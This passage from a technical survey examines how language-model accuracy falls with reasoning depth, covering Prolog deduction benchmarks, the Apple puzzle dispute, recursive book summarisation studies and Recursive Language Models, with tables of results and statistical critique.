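Claude's results on the alliances don't fit the formula. At ten steps the formula predicts nine successes out of 40, and Claude had two, a shortfall that would occur by chance about once in 400 tries. At 50 steps it predicts almost none, and Claude again had two. The fitted p of 0.863 is a compromise between a steeper early decline and a few late successes. The five-step result alone gives a p of 0.81 and a 50% depth of 3.3 steps. Every model was below 50% at five steps, the shortest length tested, so the fitted 50% depth of 4.7 steps is an extrapolation.

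Many of the late successes are probably luck. A question about one pair of agents is fairly easy to guess, and the written steps contained an error in 56% of Claude's correct answers about alliances, compared with 14.5% of correct answers across all tasks.

DeepSeek's results on the variables fit worst, since it did better at 20 steps than at five. A flat line at its average accuracy would fit the data better than the fitted curve. Chapra and colleagues nevertheless state that the geometric form fits without exception. They also argue that the form is too optimistic because an early error corrupts later steps, but errors after the first can't make a flawless run less likely.

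They attribute the early collapse on the alliances to the transformer architecture. A simpler explanation may be that each step involves more work, because ten agents form 45 pairs and one new alliance can change several of them. If a step consisted of 11 small updates, each as accurate as one of Claude's steps on the variables, its accuracy would be 0.987¹¹, or about 0.87. The prompt's format also mattered. At 15 steps, Claude solved none of 20 alliance problems, even when told to restate everything after each step, but it solved four when the prompt gave each agent a numbered slot.

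### Deduction up to 22 levels deep

Reasoning models can handle much deeper problems, but their accuracy can still fall suddenly. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on a benchmark called ProloNg. Each problem lists rules and facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the model must decide whether a given statement follows from them.

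In one illustration, an employee may use a computer system if she has approval and training. Approval requires an authorised system and a verified employee. Verification requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity. The proof is four levels deep, and every branch has to hold.

ProloNg has 200 questions at each even depth from 0 to 22. Half of the statements are provable. For the others, the researchers altered one necessary fact, so guessing scores 50%. All the models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most approached chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12, fell sharply between 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22.

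Against depth, this is a plateau followed by a drop. However, a typical problem has 12 rules and facts at depth 2, 363 at depth 10 and about 6,700 at depth 20. A rough calculation shows how much of the shape this growth explains. Suppose a model answers "unprovable" whenever it fails to complete a proof. It will then get all the unprovable statements right, along with the share r of provable ones whose proofs it completes. Its accuracy is (1 + r)/2, so r is twice the accuracy minus 1. For the average of four open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three versions of Qwen, this gives:

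| Depth | Rules and facts | Accuracy | Implied share of proofs completed | Implied error rate per rule or fact |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12 | 99.1% | 98% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 35 | 97.8% | 96% | 0.13% |
| 6 | 89 | 89.5% | 79% | 0.26% |
| 8 | 189 | 84.3% | 69% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 363 | 69.8% | 40% | 0.26% |

The number of rules and facts grows thirtyfold, while the implied error rate less than doubles. Most of the sudden drop could therefore be ordinary geometric decay, plotted against an axis where each level adds far more work than the last. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 at depth 20 makes about one error per 6,200 rules and facts.

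Several models behaved in a way close to the assumption about unprovable answers. Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" beyond depth 10, and by depths 16 to 18 they gave that answer to the great majority of questions. At depth 22, DeepSeek wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable ones, but it named the altered fact in its reasoning summary in only 34 cases. In another 21, it attributed the rejection to a fact that was provable.

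The models may also have stopped working through the proofs. A conventional Prolog program solves the largest problems in about half a second, and its record of a successful proof at depth 22 typically has about 17,000 entries. GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens but averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth, which is far too few to write out a record that long. The older Qwen models, by contrast, often ran out of tokens before answering.

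Problems with more steps also have longer texts, which could lower accuracy by itself. In a second experiment, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked questions of different depths about the same programs, which were all built to depth 10 and were typically about 2,600 tokens long. The four open models got 85.5% right at depth 0, which only requires finding a single fact, and 68.3% at depth 10. In the original test, their accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%. Text length therefore accounts for part of the decline, but more than half of the decline remains when the text stays the same. But a deeper question about the same program still needs more rules and facts, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of the number of nodes.

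### Nested expressions passed between models

In a pipeline, one model often has to describe a nested structure in words for another. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the structure survives. One model turned an arithmetic expression such as (A + B) × C into a short story problem without mathematical symbols, and a second model had to recover the expression from the story. They tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions, with two to eight operations nested two to six levels deep. The models could not reason before answering.

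| Writer → reader | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5 | 100% | 95.2% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → GPT-5 | 100% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 94.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7% | 76.2% | 63.1% | 61.9% | 48.9% |
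| Qwen3 32B → Qwen3 32B | 53.3% | 48.6% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.1% |

GPT-5 declines gently, while Gemini holds steady up to depth 5 and then loses 28 points in one level. The drop comes from Gemini's writing. GPT-5 has just as much trouble with Gemini's stories at depth 6, whereas Gemini reads GPT-5's without difficulty. The number of operations can't explain the drop either, because it averages 6.8 at depth 5 and 7.1 at depth 6. (The results for depth 2 come from only 15 expressions.)

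Accuracy also depends on the form of the nesting. A writer can narrate ((A + B) × C) − D in order, as a running total, but A − (B × (C + D)) requires leaving the subtraction unfinished while explaining the rest. Suau and colleagues found lower accuracy for trees of this second kind at the same depth. At least 73.6% of all failures began with the writer, since in those cases none of the 16 readers could recover the expression. A pipeline can avoid much of this loss by passing formulas or structured data instead of stories. Larger Qwen models recovered 85% to 88% of expressions from such formats, but at most about 70% from the best stories.

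### Collapse points on kinship and rules

The first depth at which accuracy falls below 50% is a cruder summary of the decline than a fitted curve. Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Collapses*, call this the collapse depth. They measured it for five models on two older datasets, one about family relationships (depths 2 to 6) and one about applying stated rules (depths 1 to 5). Every model collapsed at depth 2 on family relationships. On the rules, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at depth 2 and the other four, including GPT-5, at depth 1.

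We can learn almost nothing about depth from these figures, because nine of the ten collapse points are at the shallowest level tested, and each dataset had only 100 questions spread over five depths. The scores also look wrong. On rule problems of depth 4, GPT-5 got 90% right when it answered directly and 0% when asked to reason first, and two other models got 0% almost everywhere. Guessing among the few possible answers would score better than 0%, so an error in reading the models' answers is more likely than a failure of reasoning.

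A collapse depth is also meaningful only if accuracy keeps falling after it drops below 50%. But Llama's direct answers to rule problems were 20% correct at depth 2, 50% at depth 3, 40% at depth 4 and 60% at depth 5.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim of a sudden collapse came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

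- **Towers of Hanoi.** Move a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker jumping.** Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding or jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River crossing.** Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too.
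- **Blocks world.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was almost perfect on Hanoi with five discs (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). It also failed river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models used fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. When the prompt included the solution method for Hanoi or checkers, the models failed at about the same size as they did without it.

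Accuracy in Hanoi seems to drop suddenly partly because it is plotted against the number of discs, and each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A model that made an error on 0.5% of moves would solve 86% of puzzles with five discs, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and 0.6% with ten. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the drop. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten discs, but before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the length of the puzzle should not affect when the first mistake occurs.

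Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. It made three main objections:

1. The models had to list every move. At about ten tokens per move, the list for 13 discs exceeds a limit of 64,000 tokens, and in someone else's rerun a model had said that it was stopping to keep its answer short.
2. River crossing with six or more pairs has no solution when the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles.
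3. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

The second objection is correct. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of Hanoi and river crossing, a boat for k people can take n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. With three seats, the limit is five pairs. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

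Output limits explain much less. They also rule out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but accuracy collapses at about eight, where the full list of moves needs only some 2,500 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That may happen, but with eight discs the first failure typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 with its randomness turned off, to test whether long answers failed only because each token is drawn at random. The model collapsed at eight discs. With randomness on, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine.

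The test with programs shows that the models knew a method for solving Hanoi. This is compatible with Apple's finding that they couldn't carry it out reliably by hand over hundreds of moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give exact figures, but his result is unsurprising because the method is in many textbooks.

In later work, models complete many more steps before failing. GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate for longer than other models on the harder checkers puzzles from the previous section. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, language models completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves, with the work split into single steps.

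### Why node accuracy can change along a chain

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models carry out a given method when the task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of five-letter words. In every turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

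They also measured the accuracy of each turn separately, taking the model's running total as given. This node accuracy fell as the conversation went on, possibly because the text was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. With a flawless history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and a likely reason for it is that models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but mistakes in the history still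 lowered their accuracy.

Of the two causes, only length affects root accuracy when a single error ruins the result, because a run that is still correct has no mistakes in its history. Self-conditioning matters when a run can recover from mistakes or when partly correct results have some value. It also makes the average accuracy over all steps lower than the per-step accuracy that determines how often a run is flawless, as do the clustered errors described in the first section.

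Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation, and they didn't refer back to their previous answers when working on a new turn. Removing old turns from the history helped models that don't think. A pipeline that gives each step a fresh context has the same advantage, as long as the values it passes on are correct.

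Reasoning also lengthened the chains that models could complete in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With it, the results were:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | 50% depth if decay is geometric |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 6,800 |
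| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1,300 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 370 |

The last column is the measured figure multiplied by ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 3.1. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, so a model could add them in groups, and 2,176 additions can be a wide problem as easily as a deep one.

### How far the 50% depth has moved

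No one has run the same long task on models from every year, so there is no single record of how the 50% depth has changed over time. The 50% depth depends on the task at least as much as on the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted 50% depth ranged from 4.7 steps on the alliances task to 53 on the variables task.

ProloNg compares models released between February and April 2026. A model that completes half the proofs and answers "unprovable" to everything else scores 75%. The average score of the four open models falls to 75% at a depth of about 9, and GPT-5.5's score does so somewhere between 16 and 20. That is about twice the depth, but problems grow so quickly with depth that the ones at GPT-5.5's threshold have roughly 8 to 22 times as many rules and facts. Older tests of this kind stopped at a depth of five. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the ProloNg tests,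 so GPT-5.5's figure is probably too low for the best current systems.

Task length can also be measured by the time a skilled person would need, instead of by the number of steps. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to estimate the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length, called the time horizon, was doubling about every seven months when Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about seven hours.

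Hours of human work can't be converted into a number of steps. A model working on software can run its code, notice a failure and try again, which the formula pᴺ doesn't allow for. The 50% threshold is also lenient for a subtask that other steps rely on. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

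## Quality by level in recursive book summarisation

A program can check answers to multiplication problems, logic puzzles and Towers of Hanoi, but not the quality of a novel's summary, so researchers have to ask readers how good the summary is or test whether it can be used to answer questions about the book. In 2021 Wu and colleagues did both with summaries that OpenAI's GPT-3 had built through a decomposition tree. Current models write far better summaries, but the experiment is still useful because people rated individual steps of the tree as well as the final summary.

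A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one step in the tree took. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) therefore presents the tree as a way for people to oversee AI on tasks that take too long to check directly.

### One passage from leaf to root

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each section in at most 128 tokens. These summaries were the leaves. For each node at height 1, the program joined 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarised the result. That left about 20 summaries, which the model combined in groups of up to eight until only one remained. The tree usually reached height 3. (The program cut the text by length, whereas some newer systems let the model choose its own splits.)

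Each node also received, for context, as many summaries of the preceding text as would fit. This makes the structure a computation graph rather than a strict tree, so a mistake about a character can pass to later sections as well as to higher levels.

*Romeo and Juliet* is short enough for a tree of height 2. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts at each level, from which the last column follows:

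| Level | Pieces | Total words | Words per original section |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The play | 72 | 25,433 | 353 |
| Leaf summaries | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| Height 1 | 7 | 692 | 10 |
| Root | 1 | 116 | 1.6 |

In *Romeo and Juliet*, Friar John explains why he couldn't deliver a letter telling Romeo that Juliet only seemed to be dead. The leaf summary of the section containing this scene has about 80 words, plenty to include the letter. The height-1 summary has 99 words to cover that section and about nine others, and the root summary has 116 for the whole play. At both steps, the model has to leave out something else to keep the letter. If it drops the letter at either one, the root summary will lack the reason Romeo kills himself.

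### Node scores and root scores

Labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries so that it could learn from their preferences. They also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They judged each summary only against its node's direct input, which was the text of the book for a leaf and the summaries from the level below for every other node.

These ratings are therefore close to node accuracy, and they can't detect inherited errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A labeller rating the next node up would see a marriage proposal in that node's input and would have to accept a summary that repeated it.

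Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They chose the simpler design because their models could process little text at once and because consulting the book would have made the labellers' task harder.

The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for GPT-3 to have seen them in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's. The best model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%, but on average it scored well below the human writers.

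These full-book scores were significantly lower than those for any individual task in the tree. Wu and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the full-book score reflects errors from every level. Writing the root summary is one of the individual tasks, so the root summary scored higher when judged against the model's input than when judged by someone who knew the book.

The drop in quality probably has causes besides inherited errors. Someone who has read the whole book can also object that the summary omits something, even if each node had good reason to leave it out. We can't compare the drop with the independence baseline, because a rating of 5 out of 7 is not a probability of being right and the paper gives no average ratings for each level.

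### Training higher up the tree

The upper levels do not seem to have been the weak point, because training on them did not clearly help. Wu and colleagues trained some models only on the first subtree, meaning the first node at height 1 and the 10 to 13 leaves below it. These models did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, although they had not been trained to combine summaries of summaries. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite having more training data.

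Extra rounds of training on leaves, however, generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, although nobody measured the effect systematically. One likely reason is that better leaf summaries gave the model clearer input.

Labellers also agreed with one another less often when they found the input summaries less coherent, so training on the upper levels too early meant learning from noisy judgements. Wu and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the disappointing results. Another is that they had not tuned the settings of their largest models much, because of the cost.

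Wu and colleagues also suspected the mix of tasks. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves, whereas leaves make up roughly 90% of a finished tree. Consistent with this, the best full-tree model was worse at the lower levels and better at the upper ones than the best first-subtree model, with a similar result for whole books. But the last full-tree model was worse at every level, which a shift in emphasis would not explain. They had no good explanation for this and could not rule out a bug or chance differences between training runs.

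### Answering questions from the summaries

Question answering measures more directly what information reaches the root. Wu and colleagues gave a separate question-answering model either the root summary or all the summaries one level below it (depth 1), and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. On ROUGE-L, an overlap measure, the model scored 21.03 with the depth 1 summaries and 18.47 with the root summary.

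The final combining step therefore lowered the score by about an eighth, but it also shortened the text. The depth-1 summaries together averaged 719 tokens on another set of books, while the root was limited to 384 and most upper-level summaries were closer to 192. A longer root summary might have scored as well as the level below.

In a small trial, the answers retained at the root depended heavily on what the model was asked to keep. For 100 questions, Wu and colleagues reran the whole tree with the question included at every node, asking the model to answer it or, if it could not, to summarise whatever was relevant. The root contained a correct answer to 29 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Partly correct or inferable answers fell from 12 to 8.

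The text went through the same tree in both cases, so the number of levels can't explain the difference. An ordinary summary has to leave out most details before anyone knows which will matter. However, the researchers judged the answers themselves, and some questions were unanswerable because the dataset had paired them with the wrong book. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every new question requires another pass through the whole book.

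### Lost detail, missing context and false statements

A summary can lose quality on its way up the tree because true details disappear, because a node lacks the context to understand its input, or because the model adds something false. The trial with questions mainly concerned lost detail, which was also the problem with one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Some losses are hard to prevent by choosing details better at each node. If a book builds up resentment between two characters through dozens of small hints, each hint may be too minor for its section's summary, so the theme never reaches the level where it would look important.

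The mistake about the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* came from missing context. Mystery novels pose a similar problem, since a clue may seem irrelevant until a much later chapter. The model also had trouble with flashbacks and changes of scene.

The most frequent complaint was that the model mixed up characters and attributed one character's actions to another. In one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, a girl called Mo dies in a crash and later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. In the book, the narrator is the one who dies, and she watches her friends and family as a ghost. Joining summaries from different sections probably makes such mix-ups more likely, because the model gets names and pronouns without the scenes that show who they refer to.

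Other false statements came from GPT-3's memory. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. When the researchers changed the names in a *Harry Potter* book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. A correct detail in the root summary may therefore have come from the model's memory rather than from the summaries below it.

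### Fewer levels with larger sections

Later models can read much more text at once, so they need fewer leaves and levels. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, tested whether this makes summaries more coherent. They used 100 new books averaging 190,000 tokens, and compared a tree with a chain in which the model reads one section after another and keeps updating a single summary. The score is the percentage of sentences that don't confuse a reader, as judged by GPT-4:

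| Claude 2, method | Sections of 2,048 tokens | Sections of 88,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tree | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| Chain of updates | 78.6 | 90.9 |

An average book has about 93 leaves with the smaller sections and three with the larger ones. Section size made almost no difference to the tree but a large difference to the chain, probably because the opening of a book goes through some 90 rewrites in the long chain but only a few in the tree. Chang and colleagues also point out that updating a summary requires more complicated instructions than merging several.

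Human annotators found the same ranking in summaries by GPT-4. They marked 353 confusing passages in the tree's summaries and 840 in the chain's. The most common problem in both was a person or thing that the summary didn't explain. But the annotators preferred the chain's level of detail in 83% of comparisons and the tree's in 11%. The coherence score also doesn't measure accuracy to the book, so a fluent summary of events that aren't in the book could get full marks.

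Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, checked the facts. They hired people who had already read one or more of 26 new books, and had them judge 3,158 claims from summaries built with trees. The readers also commented on each summary as a whole:

| Model | Tokens per section | Claims faithful | Claims unfaithful | Summaries with chronology errors | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
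| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 36% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 50% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 62% | 65% |

(The remaining claims had partial support or were impossible to verify.)

The average book had 121,000 tokens. Claude could usually read a book in one piece and GPT-4 Turbo in two, whereas the other models needed about 60 leaves. The two models with large sections made the fewest chronology errors, as we would expect if small sections deprive a model of context. But GPT-4 Turbo's claims were no more faithful than GPT-4's, and it omitted important material more often. Since each model used only one section size, we can't separate the effect of the tree from that of the model.

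When reading a book in one piece, Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries, whereas the GPT-3 trees had favoured the beginning. Only five of the 130 summaries contained nothing but faithful claims.

### Giving the upper levels access to the book

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried something close to what the OpenAI team had wanted. They passed sentences from the original text up the tree, so that the model could consult them while merging summaries. Their main tests used 194 novels and 151 sets of court documents, cut into sections of 8,000 tokens. The scores below, for Llama 3.1 70B, measure how well the facts in its summary match those in a summary by a human expert:

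| What the model works from | Novels | Court documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| The text in one piece, cut off at the length limit | 35.2 | 41.5 |
| Summaries only | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected sentences from the text only | 23.5 | 42.7 |
| Summaries and selected sentences | 45.6 | 49.7 |

The ordinary tree did better than reading the text in one piece, so more levels don't always make the root summary worse. Adding sentences from the source improved the tree slightly. Using only those sentences was much worse for novels, because they included minor dialogue and description that a summary would have condensed, which took up space.

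Ou and Lapata also checked individual claims about one novel by hand. With summaries only, 59.1% of the claims were correct, 27.3% contradicted the book and 13.6% had no basis in it. With the added sentences, 72.7% were correct. These percentages fit 13 and 16 correct claims out of 22, so the improvement may amount to three claims. Ou and Lapata warn in their abstract that repeated merging can amplify false statements, but they compare only finished summaries and do not count errors at each level.

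### How much detail survives

Lost detail is easy to measure when a system has to retrieve specific facts. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) had a system answer 1,540 questions about long conversations using only summaries written before it knew the questions. It got 24.5% wrong, and in 41.3% of these cases the summary lacked the necessary information. In others the summary was too vague, for instance because "Sweden" had become "her home country". The vaguer wording is still true, so a check for false statements would miss the loss.

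*Semantic Compression Trees* (2026) stored each scientific paper as a tree, with one or two sentences at the root. To answer a question, the system compared it with the roots, chose a paper and searched further down its tree. It chose the right paper 20.2% of the time. Searching deeper changed the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the lower levels of the wrong paper can't contain the answer. About 59% of the words in the relevant passages appeared somewhere in the selected summaries, but fewer than 1% of the passages appeared intact.

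He estimates how many findings a team of research agents would lose with each extra level by assuming that 57% survive every additional tier of summaries, the same rate as for single search results. A team with two tiers would then deliver 57% as many findings as one agent that reads everything, one with three tiers 33%, and one with four 19%. He also estimates about a one in 16 chance that instructions go wrong each time they are passed down, which lowers the figures to 54%, 29% and 15%.

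These projections come from a single step and may be too pessimistic. An agent that reads a search result and rightly ignores it counts as having lost a finding. A model told to preserve the findings in a report might keep many more.

*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test. A model breaks a text into statements, ordered from main points to details, and writes multiple-choice questions about each. Another model answers the questions from summaries of different lengths. If it answers k of the N questions at one level of detail correctly, the summary's loss at that level is N − k. This would show whether a summary drops minor details before main points, which a single score can't show. The levels refer to detail in the original text, so finding where in a tree the losses occur would require repeating the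 test on the summaries at each height.

### Errors at each merge level

Few studies count errors level by level, partly because checking claims about a book is laborious. Readers had to reason indirectly from the text to spot half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed. Even Claude 3 Opus, with the whole book in its prompt, did not reliably find unfaithful claims.

*RAPTOR* (2024), which builds trees of summaries for searching long texts, examined whether false statements spread to higher layers. In one example, a summary wrongly described two characters as sisters. The researchers reviewed the parent nodes and found that such errors were mostly minor and did not spread. A summary drops most of its input, so it will often drop a minor false detail along with the true ones. Errors about the main plot are more likely to survive.

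*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that small changes built up, with more distortion in longer chains. This differs from the result for recursive summarisation, perhaps because a translator has to carry every detail forward.

The type of false statement may matter too. According to *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), 95% of the factual errors in book-length summaries by six models added information from outside the text, and 5% distorted what it says. For the one novel that Ou and Lapata checked by hand, the ordinary tree's summary had twice as many contradictions as unsupported additions, but the two were equally common when the model read the text in one piece. The balance may therefore depend on the method, the model and how researchers classify errors.

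*InfoOrgBench* (2026) reports error rates by level for a related task, in which AI agents sort scattered information into a hierarchy. The upper level had more errors than the lower one in all three types of task, and many of the upper-level errors did not result from lower-level ones. When agents sorted design documents for a software project, 596 of 1,250 results had errors in assigning proposals to teams but none in grouping the documents for each proposal. In one case, an agent correctly assembled a proposal about storage and then filed it under apps. In another type of task, agents often failed to create an upper level, and one made 13 top-level folders for 13 subtasks that belonged to two projects.

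## Recursion depth in models that call themselves

The program that built the book-summary trees fixed their shape in advance. A Recursive Language Model instead decides as it runs how to split its input and when to call itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) designed this system for inputs too long for a model to read at once, and describe it in *Recursive Language Models*. They also ran the same questions with four limits on recursion depth, which few others have done.

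### How the system works

An ordinary language model reads its whole prompt. A Recursive Language Model keeps the prompt in a variable in a Python session, and the model sees only the parts that its own code retrieves:

1. The system loads the prompt into a variable. It tells the model how long the prompt is, shows it the opening words and explains how to reach the rest.
2. The model writes code, for instance to print a few lines or to cut the text into batches.
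3. The session runs the code. The code can send any slice of the text to a language model, with a question about it, and store the reply in another variable. A short loop can make thousands of these sub-calls.
4. The model sees a shortened version of what the code printed and writes more code.
5. When the model marks an answer as final, the system returns it and stops.

In one test, the prompt listed 787 trivia questions, each with a user ID. The task was to list every pair of users who both had at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. The list didn't give the questions' categories, so code alone could not identify them. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, split the list into eight batches and made a sub-call to classify the questions in each. Code then collected the 131 qualifying users and listed their 8,515 pairs. The batches are the leaves of a decomposition tree,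 and the root combines their answers in code, which can produce a list of that length without errors.

### What each recursion depth allows

At recursion depth 0, the model can write code but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1, its code can call an ordinary language model, which reads a slice of the input and replies directly. At depth 2, a sub-call can start another Recursive Language Model with its own Python session, and that model can call ordinary models. Depth 3 allows one more layer of sessions. These depths are upper limits, so a model may use fewer levels.

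Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder on four benchmarks. CodeQA has 50 multiple-choice questions about software repositories. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 research questions, each with 1,000 documents to search. OOLONG has 50 questions about totals, such as which of two categories is more common in a long list, so the model has to classify nearly every line. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions that ask for pairs of users, scored by how well the listed pairs match the correct ones.

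| Model and benchmark | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
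| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The largest gains come at depth 0, before any recursion, because many of the inputs on CodeQA and all of those on BrowseComp-Plus are too long for the models to read directly. Beyond depth 0, GPT-5's score on the pairs rises steadily with depth, from 43.9 to 76.0. Between depths 1 and 2, Qwen3-Coder's score drops from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG but rises from 44.7 to 68.0 on BrowseComp-Plus. In the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls, so recursion also moved work to a smaller, weaker model.

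### Which differences exceed sampling error

With accuracy p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 50%, that is ±22 percentage points with 20 questions, ±14 with 50 and ±8 with 150. The margin for a difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, or ±31, ±20 and ±11 points. Using the actual scores gives:

| Change in recursion depth | Questions | Difference | Margin of error |
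|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs, 0 → 3 | 20 | +32.1 | ±29 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG, 0 → 1 | 50 | +20.0 | ±19 |
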